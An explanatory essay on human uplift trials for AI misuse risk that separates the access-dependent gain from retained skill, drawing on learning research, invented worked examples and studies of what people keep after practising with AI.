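# Separating access-dependent uplift from lasting skill in studies of dangerous AI capabilities

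## What uplift trials measure and why lasting skill matters

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's results on a task, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. This difference is called the uplift. Governments, AI companies and research groups use these trials to find out whether a model would help someone prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

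Two people with no training in a field might both pass a difficult task with a model's help, then lose access a week later when the company behind the model bans their accounts. One learned what each step was for and can do the task again alone, but the other followed the model's replies line by line and now cannot get past the start. Researchers need to distinguish these two people to know what the ban achieved. The usual trial counts both as successes and cannot distinguish them, because researchers stop measuring while everyone in the AI group still has the model.

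### The design of a trial

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describe human uplift studies as randomised controlled trials, or something close to them, that measure how far AI access shifts human performance relative to a counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have achieved without the model. Researchers can't observe the same person with and without the model at the same time, so they randomly assign participants to groups with or without access. Random assignment balances prior knowledge, motivation and manual skill across the groups on average, so a difference in results too large to attribute to chance is evidence that access caused it.

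*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. It brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a request) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no teaching in the laboratory work.

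The meaning of an uplift figure depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running them, and found that this varies widely. Some studies limit the control group to basic search, while others allow human experts or alternative software. One interviewee said that a control condition is "always relative to something". The same amount of uplift is therefore a different finding when the control group had internet search than when it had a human adviser.

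Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the task has to stand in for a step towards harm. Active Site used five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool in place of a dangerous one. The researchers left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Any such choice limits what the result covers. As another of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, a study that finds no uplift along one route to harm has not ruled out uplift along the routes it did not examine.

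The last element is the success criterion, a measurable line between pass and fail. To pass overall in the Active Site trial, a participant had to complete three core tasks, each with its own threshold, such as the share of cells still alive after a third round of growth. Each task also had an easier milestone for partial progress. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so that graders could not tell who had used a model. Participants did know which group they were in, and their expectations of AI may have affected how they worked.

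An uplift figure does not distinguish between the two people described at the beginning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 people with a model pass and 25 of 100 people without one do. The uplift is 15 percentage points, whether all or none of those who passed with the model could repeat the work alone. Better randomisation, more careful grading or a larger sample would not show how many could. That would require testing them again without the model. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues collected their last data on 22 August 2025, the final day of study activities. This end date is not a flaw in the trial, because they designed it to measure what novices achieve with AI.

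### Written, computer-based and hands-on tasks

Many uplift studies involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions to programming projects, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated from task to task between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each under a single condition. The alternating design controls for differences in ability between people, but anything a participant learned from a model in one task could carry over to the next, when they no longer had the model.

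In a written task, the model can produce the answer that researchers grade. A participant who reads, understands and remembers that answer gets the same score as one who pastes it in. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which makes it hard to treat an assisted score on such a task as a measure of the participant.

Laboratory tasks require participants to do more of the work themselves. The Active Site tasks required dexterity, the use of unfamiliar equipment and the ability to keep samples free of contamination, none of which a language model can supply through a chat window. Participants could reasonably be expected to keep some of the skill they practised. But the control group used the same equipment for the same eight weeks and could have gained the same manual skill, so the question is whether people who practised with a model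 finish with more or less of it than the control group.

A single task can also involve both kinds of work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. They traced many failures in one bench task to a choice participants had made earlier at the computer, often on a model's bad advice. A pass or fail on such a task depends on at least two abilities, and a person who loses access to the model could keep one and lose the other.

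Cyber security is a special case because the real work, like the test, happens at a computer. A test can therefore come close to the real activity, although one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues named the realism of practice networks as a main worry. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that RAND, a research institute, ran with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. AI tools have advanced since then. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than 2025 language models did, even to people without special expertise. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, so someone who hands it a whole job may get very little practice.

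### Performance and learning

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or immediately after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Mental Model of Human Learning*, describe retention as the maintenance of knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and transfer as the ability to apply them to situations and tasks beyond those a person trained on.

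Experiments gave researchers reason to distinguish performance from learning. In a classic 1930 study described by Soderstrom and Bjork, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end each time and steadily made fewer errors. Another never found food and made the most errors. The third found none until day 11, and until then it made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once food appeared, its errors dropped immediately to about the level of the group that had always found it. The rats in the third group had been learning the maze during the first ten days, even though their behaviour had not shown it.

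Stelmach's 1969 study of ladder climbing bears more directly on uplift trials because it compares two groups during practice and again later. One group rested more than it practised, and the other practised more than it rested. The rested group climbed more rungs during training, but the group with little rest had caught up on a test after a delay. An investigator who stopped at the end of training would have reported a clear advantage for rest. That advantage was real, but it reflected the training conditions rather than a lasting difference in skill.

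Soderstrom and Bjork also cite manipulations that have opposite effects on performance and learning, where the conditions that produce the most errors during practice produce the most learning. For example, spreading practice out over time usually helps long-term learning, while massing it together usually helps short-term performance. None of these experiments involved a machine that supplies answers, so they cannot show whether people who practise with AI end up more or less skilled than others. But they do show that a person's score during practice is an unreliable guide to their later score, so assisted performance in an uplift trial is not a reliable measure of what participants have learned.

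### Effects with and effects of a technology

A second distinction comes from research on computers in education. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) separate effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* it, which are the later consequences for that person's thinking when the technology is away. In the earlier article *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon called the second kind durable and generalisable "cognitive residues".

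An ordinary uplift trial measures an "effect with" the model. The second person in the opening example shows a large "effect with" the model and no "effect of" it, or possibly a harmful one if following instructions took up time that person would otherwise have spent learning. Trattner (2026) makes this point about fact-checking tools in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, where the same system can raise performance now and have a positive, null or negative effect on what its users later do alone. Salomon and colleagues held that both kinds of effect depend on the user's "mindful engagement" in the partnership, which would explain how two people with the same model and the same score could learn such different amounts.

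The two distinctions overlap, but learning and performance differ in when the measurement takes place and how lasting the change is, while effects "with" and effects "of" a tool differ in whether the tool is present. A researcher who removes the model for the last hour of a trial learns something about effects of the model but nothing about retention, because no time has passed. Trattner therefore asks for a delayed test that uses new problems and gives participants neither the original tool nor any AI that does the same job. Trattner also insists on a stated comparison. A group that practised with AI may later do better than a group that did not practise at all and worse than one that practised the same tasks without AI, so the formulas for the access-dependent and retained parts of a gain must be defined against a specific comparison.

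Salomon, Perkins and Globerson also asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine. Assisted performance reflects the ability of the joint system, so it is the right measure for an attacker who can count on having a model throughout, but not for one whose access a provider can cut off.

### Skill, kept materials and nothing

When access to the AI ends, a user may be left with skill, kept materials, or nothing useful. Skill is what the person has learned. Kept materials are the notes, code, saved answers and physical products they still have. Many people will have some of each.

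In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993), who drew the "with" and "of" distinction with two coauthors, considers a student who keeps careful notes on medieval history. He treats the student and the notebook as one system, the "person-plus", and says that part of what this system has learned is in the notebook, whereas most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head. If the student can easily find an idea in the notebook, it may matter little whether the idea is stored there or in memory. Perkins concedes that even a well-indexed notebook is no exact substitute for facts that someone knows by heart. Writing good notes also tends to help the student remember the material, so what the notebook holds and what the student knows are hard to separate in practice.

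For misuse, the difference between saved outputs and lasting skill matters because they pose different risks after a user loses access to the model. An account ban does not affect a working program that the user has already saved. The user can still run it without understanding it and can send copies to others. But the program may fail the first time the target changes, and a user without skill won't be able to fix it. Skill takes longer to pass on and fades with disuse, but a skilled person has some chance of adapting.

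Researchers who test people without the model also have to decide which other resources to take away. Participants in the Active Site trial kept laboratory notebooks. If Active Site had retested them a month later without the model, a test that allowed the notebooks would have measured their skill and kept materials together, while a test without the notebooks would have come closer to measuring skill alone. Both tests would count as unassisted, so a result without AI is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the access regime, Trattner's term for the list of permitted resources.

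### Who runs the trials and what depends on them

The field is small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Six concerned biology, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Three were unlikely to be made public, for commercial or security reasons. Some trials come from developers and others from outside groups. Active Site received funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the RAND cyber trial. A member of the Active Site team, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Adding a delayed test would increase both the cost and the work.

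The results of uplift trials inform decisions about how to release a model and how strictly to guard it. Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and according to Zhang and colleagues, this contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. Laws are also beginning to cover model evaluations in general, which include uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

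The METR post suggests running large uplift trials perhaps twice a year, because they take too long to fit between the end of a model's training and its release. Each model would also get quicker tests, and its safeguards would be tightened afterwards if a trial turned out badly. A few months at higher risk may be tolerable, it says, where misuse is unlikely and the release is reversible, which excludes models that a company cannot roll back. But even a company that can withdraw a model completely cannot take back what people learned from it in the meantime, or the files they saved. How far such a release is reversible therefore depends on how much of the uplift users keep, and a trial doesn't measure this if it ends while participants still have the model.

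## Defining the access-dependent gain and the retained gain

To measure how much of an uplift people would keep, researchers need a group that practises with the model and then takes the test without it. Ordinary trials do not include this group. Researchers can find out whether practice with AI also makes people better at using AI by adding another group that practises without the model and first gets it at the test.

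### Four averages

Let *h* (history) be 1 if people practised with AI and 0 if they practised without it. Let *a* (access) be 1 if people have AI during the test and 0 if they do not. Y(h,a) is the average result for people with that history and access. In the invented example below, Y is the share of people who pass, and those with h = 0 practised the same tasks for the same time with internet search.

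| | No AI at the test | AI at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Practised without AI | Y(0,0) = 20% | Y(0,1) = 45% |
| Practised with AI | Y(1,0) = 26% | Y(1,1) = 60% |

The usual uplift is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which here is 40 percentage points. Subtracting Y(1,0) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged, so

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

The first bracket is the retained gain, the advantage that people who practised with AI still have when nobody has AI at the test. It is 26 − 20 = 6 points. The second is the access-dependent gain, the further advantage those people get from having AI at the test. It is 60 − 26 = 34 points.

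The equation holds for any numbers, but its two parts represent the access-dependent gain and the retained gain only if researchers measure all the averages at the same time, on comparable tasks, in randomly assigned groups. An ordinary trial measures the 60% and 20% pass rates but not Y(1,0). The retained gain could then be anywhere from −20 points, if nobody who practised with the model could pass without it, to 40 points, if losing the model made no difference.

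A "gain" in this sense can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word "uplift" implies improvement, although a treatment effect can be positive or negative. It also notes that AI organisations use the word inconsistently. OpenAI, for instance, has applied it to changes in performance between versions of a model.

The 34 points also do not show that using the model damaged people's skills. People in the example pass far less often once the model is gone, but they still do better than people who never had it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a fall in performance after people lose a useful resource is not by itself evidence that using it harmed their competence. The loss of the resource and a change in the person can produce the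 same fall, and only a comparison with people who have a different history of using it can distinguish the two.

Both gains are averages. A retained gain of 6 points could mean that practice with access enabled 6 people in every 100 to pass unaided who would otherwise have failed, or that it enabled 15 to pass and caused 9 others to fail who would have passed after practice without access. We can't tell these cases apart from the four averages, because no one can observe the same person after both kinds of practice.

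### The same uplift, divided differently

The 40 points can also be split by counting AI access at the test first and earlier practice second. Giving AI at the test to people who never practised with it raises their pass rate from 20% to 45%, a gain of 25 points. Among people who have AI at the test, earlier practice with it raises the rate from 45% to 60%, another 15 points.

Both divisions are correct, but they apply to different situations. The 34-point figure applies to people who have been using a model and then lose access to it, for example through an account ban. The 25-point figure applies to people who first use a model when they need it. The 15-point figure is how much earlier practice adds for someone who will have AI anyway.

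The divisions differ because practising with AI is worth 6 points to people tested without it and 15 points to people tested with it. The difference, 9 points, is the interaction:

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 60 − 26 − 45 + 20 = 9

The uplift therefore consists of 6 points from practice alone, 25 from access alone, and 9 that appear only when a person has had both. Dividing it into retained and access-dependent gains counts those 9 points toward access (25 + 9 = 34), while the other way of dividing it counts them toward practice (6 + 9 = 15).

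Demographers face the same choice when they attribute a difference in deaths between two populations to the populations' size, age structure and death rates. *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* shows that two methods assign the interactions to different factors, so the attribution depends on the method. In an extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, retold in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, a drug works only together with a protein that it activates in the body. Neither has any effect alone, so the whole benefit comes from their interaction. Practice with AI could work like this. If Y(1,1) were 60% and the other three averages were 20%, the retained gain would be zero, and so would the benefit of giving AI to a newcomer.

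*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations of training and testing with and without AI, in a hospital experiment with 336 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. Half attended a 25-minute workshop in which an AI system marked the suspicious spot on each of ten lung scans and estimated the probability of cancer. The other half studied the same ten cases without AI. Everyone then judged 30 new scans, half of each group with the AI's help. Average accuracy was 67.8% for trainees who never had AI, 71.0% for those who had it only in training, 75.5% for those who had it only at the test, and 81.3% for those who had it both times.

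The total difference of 13.5 points consists of a retained gain of 3.2 and an access-dependent gain of 10.3. If access is counted first, the same total splits into 7.7 points from access and 5.8 from earlier training. The two splits differ by 2.6 points, which is the interaction. The standard errors that He and colleagues report imply a margin of roughly 3 points either way, so the interaction could be zero. Because an interaction is a difference between two differences, a trial large enough to detect an uplift may be too small to detect an interaction. The trainees took the test straight after the workshop, so even the retained gain of 3.2 points is an immediate effect.

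### Skill at using AI

One explanation for the 9 points in the invented example is that practice taught people to use AI. They may have learned to break a job into questions that the model answers well, to supply the necessary details and to notice when a reply is wrong. This skill lasts after access ends but is useful only with access, so a test without AI cannot detect it. People who have it may score no better on such a test than people who don't, and then do much better once both groups get a model again.

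The retained gain leaves this skill out because it is defined by a test in which nobody has AI. To find it, researchers have to compare Y(1,1) with Y(0,1), the outcomes of two groups that both have AI at the test but practised differently. In the example, the difference is 15 points, including the 6 that people could also use unaided. Someone who loses one model and finds an equivalent one could recover all 15.

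Practitioners who run uplift trials already worry about this skill. One told Paskov and colleagues that they expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people conflate how well users do with AI now and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they were much better at using it. A trial that recruits people new to AI and gives them an afternoon with the model can measure only how well they do now.

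Data from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that longer-standing users of its Claude models were more likely to get successful responses. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, from The Decoder, puts the difference at about 4 percentage points after controlling for task type, model, use case and country. Claude judged from the transcripts whether each conversation had succeeded. The comparison also wasn't randomized, so some of the difference may exist because people who get poor results stop using the product.

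The hospital experiment avoids that problem. Among trainees who had AI at the test, those who had also trained with it overrode 15.5% of its correct judgements, compared with 22.8% for those who had not. When the AI was wrong, both groups overrode it about two-thirds of the time. The AI-trained group overrode wrong judgements more often only when He and colleagues raised the probability threshold for counting a scan as malignant according to the AI from 50% to 95%. Training with AI seems to have helped people accept good advice, but the evidence that it helped them reject bad advice is weaker. These figures do not isolate skill at using AI, because a trainee who reads scans better will also agree more often with a correct AI.

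Subject knowledge can produce an interaction in the same way. Someone who understands a task can describe it better to the model and catch more of the model's mistakes, so the same knowledge helps more with the model than without it.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. In the invented example, earlier practice with AI multiplies the pass rate by 1.30 for people tested without AI (26 ÷ 20) and by 1.33 for people tested with it (60 ÷ 45), so the 9-point interaction almost disappears when measured as a ratio. A 9-point interaction is therefore a reason to look for skill at using AI, but researchers need other evidence, such as records of what people asked and which replies they accepted, before concluding that they have found it.

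### What the comparison group did

Suppose the comparison group, instead of practising with internet search, did not practise at all and scores 8% on the test without AI. The retained gain of people who practised with AI is then 26 − 8 = 18 points, three times the earlier figure, although their own score has not changed. The total uplift rises from 40 to 52 points. The access-dependent gain is still 34 points because it is the difference between two scores from people who practised with AI.

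People would have gained 12 of the 18 points anyway from practice with internet search. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a real case with similar proportions. A single learning session raised the test scores of students who were not allowed AI by 1.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary between people. Students given access to AI during the session gained about a quarter more. The AI group would therefore have made most of its gain by studying without AI. The 1.02 figure compares students with their own earlier scores, so it only approximates a comparison with people who did not study.

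In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) defines the change in capability as a person's unassisted performance after a period of AI use minus their unassisted performance before it. If everyone in the invented example started at 8%, the AI group improved by 18 points and the search group by 12, so the retained gain against search practice is 6 points. Had the AI group reached only 15%, its members would have improved by 7 points, but their retained gain against search practice would have been −5. The claims that AI practice "built skill" and that it "impaired skill" could then both be true of the same people, because the first compares them with their own starting point and the second with the search group.

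*The selection of comparators for randomized controlled trials of health-related behavioral interventions* (Freedland et al., 2019), written on behalf of an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health, recommends that researchers choose the comparator that best serves the trial's main purpose, while allowing for the comparator's limitations and the obstacles to using it. The purpose of a misuse trial is to learn what a model adds to the skill of possible attackers, so the right comparator depends on what those people would have done without the model.

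Some attackers would have pursued the same aim with textbooks and search engines. The right comparison for them is practice with internet search, and practice with the model adds 6 points of lasting skill. Others would never have started, or would have given up early, without a model that made the work look manageable. Their gain should be measured against no practice, which makes it 18 points. A population of attackers may contain both groups. If 70% would have practised anyway and 30% would not, the average gain is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 18 = 9.6 points, assuming both groups learn equally well. Those percentages have to come from evidence about attackers, because a trial can't supply them.

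A third kind of attacker would otherwise have used a different model. The comparison group should then practise with that model, so that the result measures what releasing one more model adds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of this type, though without a test after access ended. Twenty participants planned how to reconstruct a virus, some with an unreleased version of Beam and others with Kimi K3. One participant in the Kimi group earned about 85% of that group's combined score. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but comparing two models can only show whether one helps more than the other. If both helped equally, the difference would be zero. A finding that neither helps therefore needs a group with no model, or a convincing argument from how low the scores were.

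*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over what open documents, search engines and common software already allow. It recommends at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, AI working alone, and people working with AI. None of these provides Y(1,0), so the design cannot measure a retained gain. The AI-alone condition can still suggest whether people were just passing on the model's answers.

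Whichever comparator a study uses, participants must actually work under the conditions it specifies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that members of a control group can use commercial chatbots after hours. If people in the search group secretly practise with AI, their history becomes more like the AI group's and the measured retained gain tends towards zero. If people secretly use AI during a test meant to exclude it, Y(1,0) rises and the access-dependent gain looks too small. A trial with both problems could make lasting skill look either larger or smaller than it is.

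### Trattner's two quantities

Trattner defines two measures that correspond closely to the access-dependent gain and the retained gain. He devised them for fact-checking tools, so using them in misuse trials goes beyond their original purpose.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the average difference in later performance between people assigned to one kind of practice and people assigned to a named alternative. After a delay, both groups take a test on new claims, without AI and with the same resources. When the comparison is between practice with AI and practice with internet search, the ETE is the retained gain, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), measured after that delay.

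The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is how much having the tool changes current performance, on average, among people who have had the same kind of practice. For people who practised with AI, it is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), the access-dependent gain. Trattner warns that the name is misleading, because the TRC measures a current advantage and does not show that anyone has lost skill or become psychologically dependent. Researchers estimate it by randomly assigning who has the tool when they measure performance.

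Trattner insists on new claims because a person who sees an old claim again may remember the verdict. This requirement needs care in a misuse trial, because an attacker who can repeat a memorised procedure on the same task may already be dangerous. An attacker who faces a changed target has to adapt, so a misuse trial may need one retained gain for the practised task and another for an altered one.

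Trattner's own example, also invented, uses two comparison groups. After a delay, people who practised with AI judge 70% of claims correctly, as do people who practised without it, while people who did no additional practice judge 60% correctly. The ETE is therefore zero relative to practice without AI and 10 points relative to no additional practice. The TRC is 20 points. If the estimates are precise enough, the benefit is "on loan" relative to practice without AI, meaning that the tool helps while it is present but its users end up with the same skill as the comparison group. Relative to no additional practice, the tool has built capability.

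He arranges the possible combinations in a grid of nine. In the terms used for misuse trials, it looks like this:

| | Negative retained gain | Negligible retained gain | Positive retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI helps at the test** | AI helps now, but its users end up less skilled than the comparison group | The benefit is on loan | AI helps now, and its users end up more skilled |
| **AI makes no material difference at the test** | Users end up less skilled | No material difference on either measure | Users end up more skilled |
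| **AI harms performance at the test** | AI hinders now, and its users end up less skilled | AI hinders now, with no lasting difference | AI hinders now, but its users end up more skilled |

The bottom row can occur, since a model can mislead people who rely on it and Trattner's framework includes fallible advice. A trial that reported only a low assisted score would miss the case at the bottom right, where people learned something from practising with the model but now perform worse with it than without it.

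A result belongs in one of the nine cells only if the evidence excludes the others. Researchers first fix an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as negligible, then check whether the whole range of plausible values lies beyond the margin or within it. Otherwise the result is unresolved. If the example's 20% and 26% came from groups of 100 people each, the 95% confidence interval for the retained gain would run from about −6 to 18 points. With a margin of 5 points, that result would support neither a lasting gain nor the absence of one, so a headline that people "kept nothing" would be wrong.

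Trattner's example from a real study shows how easily such results can be inconclusive. The study randomised 552 US adults to different kinds of practice, and 474 returned after a median of eight days. People in both AI groups judged four claims with help and then four without it, and their accuracy fell by 19.4 points in one group and 27.7 in the other. Neither fall is a valid TRC, because the unassisted claims always came last, when people were more practised and perhaps more tired. The delayed comparison between the two AI groups was also inconclusive. Trattner presents the grid as an aid to interpretation and says that its labels still need validation.

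### When the two parts do not add up

Trattner's protocol measures the TRC immediately after practice and the ETE perhaps one or two weeks later. Each measurement is informative on its own, but their sum is not the uplift on either date.

The example continues with invented scores for a month later. People who practised with AI now pass 15% of the time without it, down from 26%, and people who practised with search pass 12% of the time, down from 20%. The retained gain has therefore shrunk from 6 points to 3. When the group that practised with AI can use it, they pass 55% of the time, down from 60%. Adding the later retained gain to the original access-dependent gain of 34 points would give 37, which matches neither the original uplift of 40 nor the later uplift of 43. The later uplift is the sum of the 3-point retained gain and a later access-dependent gain of 40 points. The access-dependent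 gain has grown by 6 points even though the model has not improved, because forgetting lowered the AI group's pass rate by 11 points without AI but only 5 points with it.

The difference between groups can also change over time because the comparison group's scores change, not only the AI group's. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues showed this in a reanalysis of a trial in which AI conversations corrected people's misconceptions. A shrinking retained gain may mean that people who practised with AI are forgetting, or that the comparison group is catching up. Researchers should therefore report both groups' scores at every date alongside the difference.

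Subtracting one gain from the other is also unsound when the two are measured on different tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people had an AI assistant for a task and everyone then answered follow-up questions without it. Those who had used the assistant kept some of their advantage. But the questions covered the content of the task and the cause people had proposed for the problem, and did not repeat the task itself. The difference between the gain on the task and the gain on the questions would therefore have no clear meaning, even if both were scored on the same scale.

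### Why a retained share misleads

The share of the uplift that people retain depends on the comparator, just as the retained gain does. In the example, people retain 6 of the 40 points, or 15%, but measured against people who never practised, they retain 18 of 52 points, or 35%. The share is also far less precise than it looks. With 100 people in each group, the confidence interval around the 15% would run from roughly −12% to 42%, even though the uplift itself is large and clearly positive.

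When the uplift is small, the share can take almost any value. If the estimated uplift is 2 points and the estimated retained gain is 3, the share is 150%. If chance moves the estimated uplift to −1, the share becomes −300%, although the retained gain has not changed. The same problem arises in medical studies that calculate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports a share of 38.1% for a liver enzyme, with an interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. The total effect was −0.0019 and the part passing through the intermediate step was −0.0033. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives about 174%, so the answer also depends heavily on the method of averaging.

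The review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* cites a simulation in which these proportions were unstable with fewer than 500 participants, which is more than most uplift trials have. It adds that a large share can make a trivial effect look important. For example, if people gain 1 point with a model and retain all of it, the retained share is 100%, but they have learned less than people who gain 40 points and retain 6, a share of 15%.

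Ratios of pass rates have a related weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it, which in the example gives 60 ÷ 20 = 3. This ratio is the product of 1.3 for what people keep (26 ÷ 20) and about 2.3 for what access adds (60 ÷ 26). If nobody in the control group passes, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. But an infinite ratio doesn't show how many people gained that capability or how many could use it without the model. Differences in percentage points still work when the baseline is zero, so researchers should report the retained and access-dependent gains in points, each with its own confidence interval.

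## Evidence from education and work on what people keep

Researchers studying education and office work have run a test that ordinary uplift trials omit. They let people practise or work with an AI model, took it away, and then compared their performance with that of people who had never had it. The people who had used the model did worse in some experiments, showed no detectable difference in others, and did better in a few. Most of the researchers tested people within minutes of removing the model, so there is much less evidence on what people keep for weeks or months.

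### Losses after practice with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known learning loss, from a secondary school in Turkey. Students used one of two maths assistants built on GPT-4, or no AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

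Practice grades were 48% higher for students using GPT Base and 127% higher for students using GPT Tutor than for students practising without AI. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% below the students who had practised without it. These are relative changes, so a 17% fall would take a score of 50 to about 41. Despite its larger gain in practice, the GPT Tutor group did no better and no worse on the test than students who had practised without AI, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against treating this as a gain in unassisted performance, since the tutor's safeguards only prevented most of a loss.

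*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found losses after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. People in the AI group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". They then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups faced the same three final problems alone.

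| Task | People analysed | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems or failed an attention check. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where someone weak at fractions could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment they screened people with a pretest that everyone took without AI. The exclusion rates were then almost equal, and the gap shrank to 6 points. A misuse trial that selects people for its final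 test by how well they did with the model would have the same problem.

Some of the loss may also come from reduced effort. Participants earned the same payment however many problems they solved, so skipping a problem didn't reduce their pay, and those who skipped one might still have been able to solve it. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They did not test either explanation.

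Programmers can also learn less when they have AI help. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some developers AI help while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those developers did substantially worse on a later test without AI, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Liu and colleagues list this study among those with small samples.

Two much larger studies followed students for years, but neither assigned AI at random. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph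 problems, which require moving objects on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The odds of a correct answer on word problems, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests (95% interval 2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests they rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI use. But the researchers inferred AI use from the pattern across problems and did not observe which students had used it.

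### Large assisted gains and no detectable difference afterwards

The experiment most like an uplift trial took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues analysed 487 consultants who attempted data science tasks outside their expertise. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks. One group learned to prompt ChatGPT and used it throughout. The other learned to use Google, the programmers' question site Stack Overflow and other ordinary web resources, much like the internet-only group in a misuse trial.

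The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the three tasks than those without it. Both groups then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better. BCG (2024) described the gains under the heading "Instant Aptitude Expansion for New Tasks", but that heading fits only assisted performance.

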